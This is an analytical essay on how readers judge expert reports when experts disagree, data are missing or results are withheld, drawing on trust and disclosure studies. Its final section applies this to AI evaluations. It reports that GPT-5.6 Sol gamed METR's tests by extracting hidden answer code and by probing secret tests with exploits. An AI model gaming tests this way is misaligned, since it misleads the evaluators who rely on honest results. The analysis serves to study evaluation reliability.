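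If the evidence changes, the issuer of a report may lose less trust by correcting itself than by letting others contradict it. Iles and colleagues (2022) showed people conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. The conflicting messages lowered trust in scientists compared with consistent findings, and trust fell more when researchers or studies disagreed than when a single source changed its guidance, according to Gretton and Mastroianni.

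### The dissenter's expertise and interests

In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers care who is disagreeing. They ran one experiment with 105 first-year psychology students in Australia, then repeated it online with 110 people of 22 nationalities and with 105 Australians.

Everyone read 16 news articles of about 50 words, with headlines taken from *Nature* or *Science*. In each article, a scientist made a claim, for instance that moonlit nights lure a bird called the northern black swift above 4,000 metres, and a second person called the findings "debatable". The researchers varied two facts about this dissenter:

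- **Expertise:** the dissenter worked in the relevant field or in another one. An evolutionary ecologist might become a microbiologist, but a professor remained a professor.
- **Vested interest:** the dissenter had a financial or personal reason to object, or no apparent reason. One biomedical scientist worked either at a university or for a producer of weight-loss pills.

This gives four combinations, and each participant read articles of all four kinds. The table shows their average trust in the scientist who made the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

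| Sample | Dissenter from another field | Dissenter from the relevant field | Effect of expertise (d) | Effect of vested interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.39 | 6.32 with, 6.05 without (d = 0.15) |
| International | 6.55 | 6.03 | 0.26 | Not significant |
| Australian | 7.05 | 6.55 | 0.27 | Not significant |

Participants in all three samples lost more trust in the scientist when the dissenter was an expert in the relevant field. They also believed the claim less, by 0.65, 0.30 and 0.46 points. This is sensible, because an ecologist's doubts about a bird study are better evidence than a microbiologist's. However, only participants who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning took the dissenter's field into account when they judged the scientist.

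Vested interests mattered much less. Students believed the claim more when the dissenter had a reason to object (6.06 against 5.67), but the difference was not significant in the other two samples. The effect on students' trust is unclear, because vested interest had no effect according to the paper's abstract but did have one according to its results section. Any such effect would be small (d = 0.15).

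In the third experiment, participants also rated the dissenter. Their trust in the dissenter fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when the dissenter had a vested interest, and from 5.52 to 3.39 when the dissenter's expertise was in the wrong field. However, their lower trust in a dissenter with a vested interest did not restore any trust in the criticised scientist.

Part of the reason may be that they missed the information. Asked after each article whether the dissenter had a conflict of interest, participants gave the right answer for 11.96 articles out of 16 on average, compared with 13.87 for the question about expertise. Someone who always guessed would get 8 right. If participants knew the answer for *k* articles and guessed the rest, then

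score = k + (16 − k) / 2

which gives a *k* of about 8 for vested interest and 12 for expertise. On this rough estimate, readers recognised whether there was an interest in only half of the articles.

The three samples of about 105 people provide stronger evidence than three ordinary experiments of that size, because each person rated 16 articles and the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. The effect of expertise was also similar in size all three times. But the replications reused the same articles, so a peculiarity of those 16 stories would affect every result. The researchers also assumed in their statistical model that expertise mattered equally in every story and to everyone with the same test score, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

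The small samples are a bigger problem for the findings on vested interest. The researchers planned their samples to detect an effect they called small, but it would account for 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, which is between medium and large by the usual convention. The two samples in which they found no effect therefore can't rule out one as small as the students showed.

Every article contained a dissenter, so the experiments cannot show how much readers would have trusted the scientists if nobody had disagreed. Van Antwerpen and colleagues conclude that disagreement from experts can reduce trust, but they compared it only with disagreement from less expert people.

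Worryingly for the company in the invented report, a critic employed by a competitor could do as much damage as an independent critic with the same expertise. No experiment here tests it, but I expect this would change somewhat when readers know about the rivalry between the firms, since few people have heard of rivalries over the northern black swift.

### Incompetent, biased or facing a hard question

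The experiments with bloggers and doctors left open whether disagreeing experts lose credibility because they look incompetent or because they look biased. Surveys about scientific forecasts suggest that it depends on the reader. Dieckmann, Johnson and their colleagues asked people why scientists disagree, and van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise the answers:

- People with less education, lower cognitive ability and less knowledge of the subject by their own account were more likely to blame incompetence.
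- People with more education and higher cognitive ability were more likely to point to bias, but also to the complexity and randomness of the world.
- People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were more likely to blame bias only.

These are correlations, so they don't show that education changes anyone's explanation, but they do suggest why an average trust rating can be hard to interpret. People who read the same sentence about a split among experts might explain the split differently. A reader who blames incompetence should lower the ratings of expertise on Hendriks and colleagues' questionnaire, and one who blames bias should lower the ratings of integrity. A reader who thinks the question is hard has no reason to lower either.

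The people who thought they knew the subject are the most relevant to AI reports, because these reports attract readers with strong views about the technology. If the pattern carries over, those readers will suspect that five specialists who call a model safe were influenced by whoever pays them. Less confident readers may conclude that the specialists are incompetent.

People deciding which side of a scientific dispute to believe rely most on which side has the majority, whether other researchers have replicated the result, the quality of the information and the scientists' experience. Naming the scientists' employer has less influence, which fits the weak effect of vested interests in the news experiments. The cues mattered more in a dispute about dark matter than in one about marijuana, and less to people who mistrust scientists in general. If a panel splits five to five and nobody has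 repeated the tests, readers lack two of the four main cues.

### Whether an explanation helps

If readers blame incompetence or bias when the real cause is a hard question, telling them the cause should restore some trust. Markon and Lemyre proposed this after the tap-water experiment. The evidence that it works is limited, and most of it concerns general reminders that science is uncertain, which researchers call *normalising* uncertainty.

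The most encouraging result comes from an experiment by Gretton and others (2021). Reminding people how COVID-19 guidance had changed, for example on masks, could lower experts' credibility, but the loss was smaller if people had first read that such changes are expected and are a sign of scientific progress. Rabinovich and Morton (2012) found that people shown climate projections as ranges had stronger intentions to protect the environment if they had read that debate and uncertainty are part of science than if they had read that science seeks absolute truth. That experiment concerned intentions and imprecision, so it provides little evidence about trust after a dispute.

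Normalising uncertainty did not preserve trust when it came from the official who announced the uncertainty. Han and colleagues (2018) showed people in Spain a message, supposedly from the director of the Ministry of Health, about an imaginary outbreak of H7N3 flu and a vaccine against it. One version was certain, one was uncertain, and one was uncertain but added a reminder that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. Trust in the ministry was lower after both uncertain versions than after the certain one. Perhaps the reminder sounded like an excuse. Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that normalising might work better if it came from someone other than the person admitting the uncertainty.

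There is little clear evidence that explaining uncertainty or a change in advice afterwards helps credibility. Lyons and colleagues (2020) followed a change in advice on antibiotics with a message presenting such changes as normal, and found no effect on the credibility of doctors or medical experts. But the change had not lowered their credibility, and a check suggested that readers had not taken in the brief message. Flemming and colleagues (2020) had more success with a text arguing that tentative results are acceptable. Before reading it, people who found the research in an article more tentative also tended to find the article less credible. Afterwards, this link disappeared. However, the researchers had not varied how tentative the findings were, so they couldn't tell whether tentativeness had caused the low credibility.

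None of these experiments gave readers the reason for a particular disagreement. A reader can't tell from "science changes" why five specialists think a model can break into a hospital's network and five think it can't. A specific explanation might be that the first five counted attacks in which a person had given the model a hint and the other five didn't. Schneider and colleagues came closest with their label about expert disagreement, but the label left out what the experts disagreed about, and it didn't significantly help.

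## Information deliberately held back

In the third ending of the invented report, the company refuses to publish the results of its longer tests, so a reader has to guess what they show. Economists have studied such guesses since the 1970s, usually in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In their simplest model, the reader should assume that the unpublished results are as bad as they could be.

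### Why silence can come to mean the worst grade

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) were among the economists who developed this argument, known as *unravelling*. Sah and Read illustrate it in *Mind The (Information) Gap* with a student who shows an employer only some of her grades. A version with a single grade is enough to show the steps.

Suppose the grade is equally likely to be A, B, C, D or F, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. The student can show the employer her certificate or say nothing, but she can't forge a better one. The employer values a silent student at the average grade of all silent students, and every student wants him to value her as highly as possible.

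1. If all students stay silent, the employer values each at (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 2. Students with an A or a B are worth more than that, so they show their certificates.
2. Only students with a C, D or F are now silent, and their average is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1. Students with a C do better by showing their grade.
3. The average of the remaining two grades is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so students with a D show theirs too.
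4. Only students with an F are still silent, and silence is worth 0.

Each student reveals her grade, even if she doesn't care about honesty, because the employer would otherwise confuse her with students with lower grades. If the argument applied to the invented company, its refusal to publish would mean that the model had done as much damage as possible in the tests.

The argument needs several assumptions, which Sah and Read set out:

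- The sender has the information and cannot falsify it.
- Revealing it costs nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better.
- Both sides know the range of possible results.
- Both sides know that all of this is true, and know that the other side knows it.

Real markets often fail to unravel. Sah and Read cite a study of salad dressings by Mathios (2000), in which almost all the low-fat dressings stated their fat content, compared with 60 per cent of those with an intermediate amount and 20 per cent of those with the most fat. Film studios sometimes release films without showing them to critics first, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that these films initially attract more people than they would have after a bad review, so some filmgoers evidently don't take the lack of reviews as a sign that a film is bad.

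The second assumption could also fail for an AI company, since publishing the details of a successful attack might help criminals. But the first assumption matters most for comparing withheld information with missing data, because an issuer whose data are missing has nothing to reveal.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) analysed disclosure by senders who may have no information. In the grades example, suppose half the students never received a grade because their exam was cancelled. They can't prove this, and the employer can't tell them apart from students who are hiding a grade. Each of the five grades now belongs to 10 per cent of all students, and the 50 per cent without a grade are worth 2 on average.

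Suppose first that only students with an F hide their grade. The average value of a silent student is then

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67

A student with a D is worth only 1, so she would rather stay silent as well. Once she does, the average becomes

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.57

A student with a C is worth 2, which is more than 1.57, so she shows her certificate and the process stops. The students with the two lowest grades stay silent, and the employer values them at 1.57 instead of 0, even though he reasons perfectly.

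| Silent student | Share of all students | True value | Value to the employer | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an F | 10% | 0 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Has a D | 10% | 1 | 1.57 | +0.57 |
| Has no grade | 50% | 2 on average | 1.57 | −0.43 |

In total, the students who hide bad grades gain as much as the students with no grades to show lose. A company that really hasn't run longer tests would therefore benefit from proving it, for instance by letting an outside evaluator inspect its records. A company that is hiding bad results benefits from a vague sentence such as "no results from longer tests are available".

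Withholding a bad result helps more when missing data are common. If only 10 per cent of students had no grade, students with a D would reveal it, and readers would treat silence as equivalent to a grade of 0.71. If 90 per cent had no grade, readers would treat silence as equivalent to 1.94, almost the same as an average grade. In a new field where few companies run long tests, a reader can't infer much from the absence of results.

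### Gaps in a doctor's profile

Sah and Read ran six experiments on how people interpret such gaps. The first comes close to comparing withheld information with missing data, though it used profiles of doctors rather than expert reports. They asked 493 people recruited online to imagine looking for a doctor. Patients had rated Dr Y from 0 to 100 on five qualities, such as trustworthiness and bedside manner, but participants saw only four of the ratings. Some read that the researchers had randomly removed the fifth, some that Dr Y "did not provide" it, and the rest that Dr Y "refused to provide" it.

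Participants guessed the fifth rating, knowing that the average doctor scored between 78 and 85 on each quality. They also rated Dr Y's competence, credibility and integrity, and the table gives the average of these three ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Reason for the gap | Guess at the hidden rating | Competence, credibility and integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly removed | 77.0 | 5.10 |
| "Did not provide" | 75.9 | 5.11 |
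| "Refused to provide" | 70.4 | 4.48 |

People trusted a doctor who had not provided the rating about as much as one whose rating the researchers had removed at random. The 95% interval for the difference in trust was about −0.2 to +0.2 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect. People trusted a doctor who refused to provide the rating less than either of the other two, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

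Sah and Read describe the first result as naivety, because a doctor who doesn't provide a rating has chosen to hide it. But "did not provide" could also describe a doctor who forgot. If only "refused" clearly means withholding, people did distinguish withholding from an accidental gap and trusted the doctor less. "Refused" may also have lowered the trust ratings by sounding rude. Sah and Read switched to "declined" in later experiments because they considered it less loaded.

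Dr Y's fifth rating existed but the researchers had removed it, so the accidental gap isn't quite missing data either. Participants had no reason to blame the doctor for it.

The second experiment measured how much a doctor could gain by hiding a bad rating. Each of the 1,104 participants saw one profile of a Dr Green and said how likely they were to choose this doctor. All local doctors had trustworthiness ratings between 51 and 99. Some participants saw Dr Green's rating, which was 52, 75 or 99, and the others saw a profile without it. From the answers of those who saw a rating, Sah and Read estimated that

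likelihood of choosing the doctor = −4.55 + 0.84 × trustworthiness rating

They could then calculate the break-even rating, at which a doctor would do equally well by revealing or hiding it. When the profile read "refused to provide", for example, the average likelihood of choosing Dr Green was 49.42 out of 100, so the break-even rating is (49.42 + 4.55) / 0.84 = 64.25. A doctor with a lower rating attracts more patients by hiding it.

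| What the profile showed in place of the rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the word "trustworthiness" | 87 |
| The word "trustworthiness" and a blank space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

If everyone had assumed the worst, the break-even rating would have been 51. Even a doctor who openly refused to disclose a rating did better than that, and one who left out the whole row could gain by hiding a rating well above the middle of the range. The figures are approximate because they depend on a straight line fitted to three ratings.

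The table also shows an incentive for companies to hide that they are withholding results. A company that announces it is withholding test results resembles the doctor who refused, while a company that never mentions the tests resembles the doctor who removed the row. The first company is more candid but would lose more trust, at least until someone exposes the second. Sah and Read did not test how exposure affects trust.

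### When people assume the worst

In the fourth experiment, 117 American students could compare four doctors' profiles. One of the doctors, Dr X, had a low trustworthiness rating and a strong conflict of interest. Students who saw both facts rated their likelihood of choosing Dr X at 45 out of 100 on average. The average was 70 when the profile omitted both facts and 67 when it left their rows blank, but only 48 when it stated that Dr X had "declined to disclose" them. Sah and Read conclude that people assumed the worst when they could compare several doctors and one explicitly withheld information.

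That conclusion is a little too strong. Dr X's trustworthiness rating was 50, and the lowest possible was 30, so the students reacted as if the information was bad but not necessarily the worst possible. With about 29 students per group, the real difference between declining and full disclosure could also be 10 points or more, even though the observed difference was 3. Because every student could compare profiles, the experiment doesn't show how much the comparison added to the explicit wording. Comparison without the wording evidently did little, since students still viewed Dr X favourably when the rows were blank or absent.

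Assuming the worst would not always have been correct anyway. In the fifth experiment, 310 people played doctors and decided which facts to put on their own profiles. Among those with a trustworthiness rating of 50, only 28 per cent revealed it, compared with 54 per cent of those with a 70 and 88 per cent of those with an 80. If the three ratings are equally common, the average rating of a doctor who stays silent is

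(0.72 × 50 + 0.46 × 70 + 0.12 × 80) / (0.72 + 0.46 + 0.12) = 60

A patient who assumed 50 would judge the average silent doctor too harshly. The error is even clearer with conflicts of interest. Only 62 per cent of participants with *no* conflict said so, so a patient who took silence as proof of a conflict would often be wrong.

Few of these participants seem to have considered what patients would think of missing information. Only 9 per cent mentioned this when explaining their decision about the trustworthiness rating. Most showed ratings that looked good and hid ones that looked bad. Fifty-six doctors and other health professionals behaved similarly in the sixth experiment, in which 80 per cent revealed a high trustworthiness rating and 15 per cent a low one. The few people who revealed a bad rating mostly gave ethical reasons, such as wanting to be transparent.

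### Silence in a game

Patients reading a profile may not notice missing information, or may assume it was left out by accident. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ruled out both possibilities in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, received a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everyone knew the rules, so a receiver who heard nothing knew that the sender had chosen to hide the number.

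Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers, but they often hid low ones and sometimes hid middling ones. Receivers overestimated the hidden numbers, so senders earned more by hiding a middling number than by revealing it. Senders expected these overestimates and, on average, predicted receivers' guesses correctly.

These senders were shrewder than the people who played doctors, perhaps because a game with payoffs makes players think about each other. Yet even players who had been senders for some rounds were too trusting when they became receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that receiving may be harder because players must imagine what a sender with each possible number would have done. They estimated that most players either allowed almost fully for the senders' strategy or almost ignored it. The average level of suspicion among readers may therefore conceal two quite different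 groups.

Receivers improved when they learned the hidden number after every round, and senders eventually moved towards revealing all but the worst numbers. Improvement was much slower when players lacked this immediate feedback or learned only how senders behaved overall, and there was no significant improvement when they also kept the same role throughout. Readers of safety reports are closer to this last group, since they are always receivers and rarely find out what an issuer left out.

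### People who refuse to answer

In the studies described so far, people were too generous towards those who hid something. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found the opposite in seven experiments on personal secrets. Participants repeatedly preferred a person who gave truthful but embarrassing answers over one who refused to answer. The questions concerned drug-taking, bad grades and sexually transmitted diseases, according to the Harvard Gazette (2016).

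According to the abstract of *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, people judged someone harshly for hiding an answer when that person had chosen to hide it, because the choice made the person seem less trustworthy. This suggests that withholding information harms trust in a way that an unavoidable gap does not.

People who withhold information can misjudge how others will react. In an experiment about job applications, described by Discover, 70 per cent of participants thought it better to leave a question about drug use unanswered than to admit to using drugs, but participants who played the employer preferred the applicant who admitted it. A company deciding whether to publish a bad result might make the same mistake, if readers judge companies as they judge job applicants.

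Differences in how obvious the withholding was probably explain much of the conflict with Sah and Read's results. John and colleagues' participants compared someone who had openly refused to answer with someone who had answered. Similarly, the students in Sah and Read's fourth experiment compared a doctor who "declined to disclose" with others who had disclosed. The people who saw one doctor's profile with a blank space saw no explicit refusal and had no other doctor for comparison. Sah and Read's second experiment supports this explanation. It varied the wording within a single design, and judgements became less generous as the withholding became more obvious.

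This explanation doesn't account for the game, where receivers knew that the sender's silence was deliberate and were still too generous. One possible reason is that hiding a number is a normal move in a game and reveals little about the player's character, whereas refusing to tell an employer about drug use may look dishonest. The type of information also mattered to Sah and Read's participants, who reacted much more strongly when a doctor refused to reveal a trustworthiness rating than an availability rating.

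The unravelling argument leaves out this difference between guessing the facts and judging the person. An employer who reasons as Grossman and Milgrom describe can value a silent student no lower than 0, because an F is the worst grade she could have. But the Harvard Gazette reports that John and colleagues' participants still preferred the person who had confessed over the one who had kept a secret, even after learning that the secret was less unpleasant than the confession. By then they no longer had to guess the secret, so they must have objected to the hiding itself.

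For a company, this means releasing the hidden results later may correct readers' beliefs about the model without restoring their trust in the company. But applicants and dating partners are individuals, and people may judge a company differently. They may be more lenient because they expect an organisation to keep some things confidential, or harsher because they feel a company owes the public more than a private person does.

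### Black boxes in government documents

Redaction, or blacking out parts of a document before releasing it, makes it obvious that information is being withheld. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested how redactions affect belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but some people think that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and that the government is hiding it.

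The researchers preregistered two experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses in advance. The first took place in 2014 with 2,524 Americans recruited online. All of them read a short, balanced article about the two explanations. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another group read the same documents with black boxes that seemed to hide words or sentences but covered only blank space, so both groups saw the same text. A control group read old recipes instead.

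Participants then rated how likely five statements were to be true, including that a missile had hit the plane and that the government was covering up the true cause. The researchers averaged each participant's answers into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores for stronger belief in the conspiracy. They repeated the experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new participants, this time telling readers of the redacted documents that the government had blacked out details to protect aviation safety and national security.

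| What participants read | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without redactions | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with redactions | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

"Believers" are people whose average answer was above the middle of the scale. In 2014, the redactions raised belief in the conspiracy by 0.15 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. This cancelled about 70 per cent of the drop in belief that the complete documents produced. Readers of the redacted documents did not differ significantly in belief from people who had read recipes. In 2015, the redactions cancelled about half of the drop. People already inclined towards conspiracy theories did not react more strongly to the redactions than other people did.

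These results fit the idea that readers assume hidden text is damaging, but the effect is much weaker than full unravelling would predict. Anyone who assumed the worst about the blacked-out text would have become convinced that the Navy shot down the plane. Most participants still thought this unlikely, perhaps because the visible text gave good evidence against it.

Reading the redacted documents didn't make people more suspicious than reading recipes instead. That may encourage an agency that has to choose between publishing a redacted report and publishing nothing. But the people who read recipes hadn't learned that the government was withholding any documents. If they had, they might have been more suspicious than the people who read the redacted ones.

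Nyhan and colleagues measured belief in particular claims, not trust in the government as an issuer. Two of their five statements come close to measuring trust. One, that the government was covering up the true cause, concerns honesty. Redactions made people consider it more likely in both experiments (by 0.27 and 0.18 points). The other, that the government had investigated thoroughly and found the true cause, concerns competence. With redactions, people doubted it slightly more (by 0.13 and 0.10 points), but neither change was statistically significant.

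We would expect this pattern if withholding harms an issuer's reputation for honesty more than its reputation for competence. It is weak evidence, though, because the researchers did not test whether the effects on the two statements differed. Both statements also concern a single crash, so they would not measure a more general loss of trust in the government.

The experiments also had no version in which data was missing by accident. One group could have read documents with pages lost in a fire, or a note that the radar had failed to record part of the flight. Without such a group, we can't tell whether people grew suspicious because the government was hiding something or because they couldn't see everything.

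### Whether a reason for withholding helps

It is unclear whether the explanation in the 2015 experiment helped. The effect of the redactions fell from 0.19 to 0.14 points, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a reduction of about 0.22 to an increase of about 0.12. The two experiments were also 15 months apart and used different people. A proper test would randomly assign participants in the same experiment to see redactions with or without a reason. The 2015 experiment does show that a plausible reason did not remove the suspicion entirely.

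In theory, a good reason for silence should remove it, because the sender then has a motive unrelated to bad results. In the student example, if everyone has a grade but loses three points by showing a certificate, even a student with an A would end up with 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 2 points she gets when everyone stays silent. Nobody would then reveal a grade, and an employer who knows about the penalty should treat silence as an average grade.

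The example works because the cost is the same for every grade and the employer knows the cost is real. National security, as a reason for withholding text, may meet neither condition. Readers can't check whether the blacked-out text is sensitive, and a government could give this reason whether or not it had something to hide.

If an AI company says it is withholding results because they would help attackers, a careful reader may suspect that the model succeeded, even if the company's reason is honest. A detailed record of a successful break-in is dangerous to publish, but a record of a model failing at every attempt usually is not. The company could reduce this problem by stating the overall result and withholding only the method. If it applied the same rule to every test, whatever the outcome, readers could infer less from any single omission.

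When an issuer gives no reason for withholding information, readers supply their own. In their third experiment, Sah and Read asked 709 people why a doctor's patient-satisfaction rating was missing from a profile. Most thought the doctor had left it out deliberately, and three-quarters of them suspected something unfavourable about the rating. Others thought the doctor might consider such ratings unreliable or irrelevant. Only one person concluded that the doctor probably had the lowest rating, one star.

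Thinking about why the rating was missing lowered people's average likelihood of choosing a doctor who "did not provide" it from 42 to 36 out of 100. For a doctor who "declined to provide" it, the likelihood rose from 34 to 39, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People who notice a refusal may find excuses for it when they think about it. If so, a company that states its reason may gain less than it hopes, because some readers would have thought of an innocent explanation anyway.

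None of these experiments compares withheld data with missing data inside an expert report. A new experiment could do so with few changes to the invented report. One group would read that nobody had run tests longer than four hours. A second would read that the company had run longer tests but would not publish the results, and a third would also be told that this was because the results described a method of attack. All three would see the same results from the short tests. Participants would rate the company's competence and honesty separately, then estimate the chance that the model can break into a hospital. To allow for readers' guesses about the hidden results, the experimenters could end by showing all three groups the same results from longer tests and asking about trust again.

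## AI evaluations that could not settle the question

The missing evidence in the invented report is easy to describe, because nobody ran tests longer than four hours. Evaluators of real AI models may run every test they have and still not get an answer, which makes the gap harder to describe.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers report their evaluations in a *system card*, published when they release a model. A card typically draws a conclusion about the world ("the model could not carry out a serious attack") from a test result ("the model solved 60 of 100 problems"). This inference can fail because the problems were too easy, because the testers got weaker performance from the model than a determined user would, or because the model detected the test and behaved differently.

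### From tasks to hours

METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, sums up many results in a single figure called the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. "Length" means the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it.

The test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

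METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A standard curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance with a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance with a 48-hour task.

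METR needs tasks that the model often fails to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts at 8-hour tasks and in 16 of 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. A curve through those two points, extended beyond 16 hours, falls to 50 per cent at about 52 hours. With 17 successes instead of 16, the estimate would be about 215 hours.

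This is roughly what happens as models improve. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and higher for the strongest models because they were beginning to exhaust the task suite. METR also warns against applying a measured horizon to other kinds of work. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

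A model can also score below its real ability if the testers don't bring out its best performance, which researchers call weak *elicitation*. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR then runs every test task six times and checks whether the model had enough room to finish. If the software is poorly chosen, a failure may be the testers' fault, and no one could tell this from the score.

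### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

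The estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

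Part of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks and would shrink if METR had more of them. The first row shows that part best, because it uses every attempt and a single scoring rule. There, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Changing the rule from failure to success multiplies the estimate itself by more than 20, and extra tasks wouldn't help with that. Imagine that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two are honest successes, four are honest failures and four involve cheating. Its success rate is

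- 2/10 = 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure,
- 2/6 = 33 per cent if METR discards the cheating,
- 6/10 = 60 per cent if cheating counts as success.

With a thousand attempts in the same proportions, METR would know each rate more precisely, but the three would be just as far apart.

In the real results, the two problems make each other worse. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so the scoring rule created a shortage of tasks. A horizon of 270 hours is far outside the range the suite can measure, so even a reader who thinks cheating should count as success can't rely on that number.

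Each rule is a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the attempt assumes it would have gone like the others, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The data needed to check these assumptions are missing, since nobody saw an honest attempt at those tasks. The three figures come from the same runs and don't contradict each other, although someone who sees only "11 hours or 270" in a headline could easily take them for two tests that disagree. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* avoids that impression by explaining the scoring rules along with the numbers.

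METR wrote that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This resembles the reassuring tap-water message with missing data, which disclosed a gap and then gave other evidence for the advice. But readers can't weigh METR's other evidence, because its post doesn't include the scores.

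### "At least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview

A month earlier, METR had faced the same shortage of tasks, but without a dispute over scoring. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder, a news site, quotes METR's explanation that such measurements are "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with more tasks.

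"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound because the model did too well on the tasks available, a problem that longer tasks would fix. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would need longer tasks and either a way to stop the model from cheating on them or at least a good reason to prefer one scoring rule.

The two results do not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. METR's usual rule gives GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, compared with at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, but the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 40 hours, and the other two scoring rules put it well above 16. A reader who sees only the headline numbers would also wrongly think that METR knew more about GPT-5.6 Sol, since "11.3" sounds exact and "at least 16" sounds evasive. I think "at least 16" is the more trustworthy statement, because it goes no further than the suite can support.

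The problem remains with newer models. In November, another METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

Developers have to decide what to do with a model before such questions are settled. OpenAI's rules for these decisions, its Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

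On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" for Astra, an unreleased model. The company based this on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and was still testing.

This suggests that the uncertainty comes from missing data, but OpenAI never states what was missing. The tests might have been unfinished or too easy, or the experts might have disagreed about what the results meant. A company could also honestly use the phrase whether it put the chance that the model is Critical at 5 per cent or 90 per cent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used "may meet", which is no more precise.

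The August message was a warning, and OpenAI also took precautions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. In the tap-water experiment, trust held up when the government combined an open question with caution, so a vague admission may reduce trust relatively little in this case.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported this and explained how the evidence had changed. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws that the model has to turn into working attacks. Like a horizon beyond 16 hours, a perfect score can't show how much harder the problems would have to be before the model failed. OpenAI also worried about *contamination*, the possibility that the model had seen the answers during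 training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Here OpenAI names a specific doubt, that the model may have seen these problems before, and reports what it did to address that. Unlike the August statement, which gave readers nothing to check, this lets them judge whether 20 new flaws are enough.

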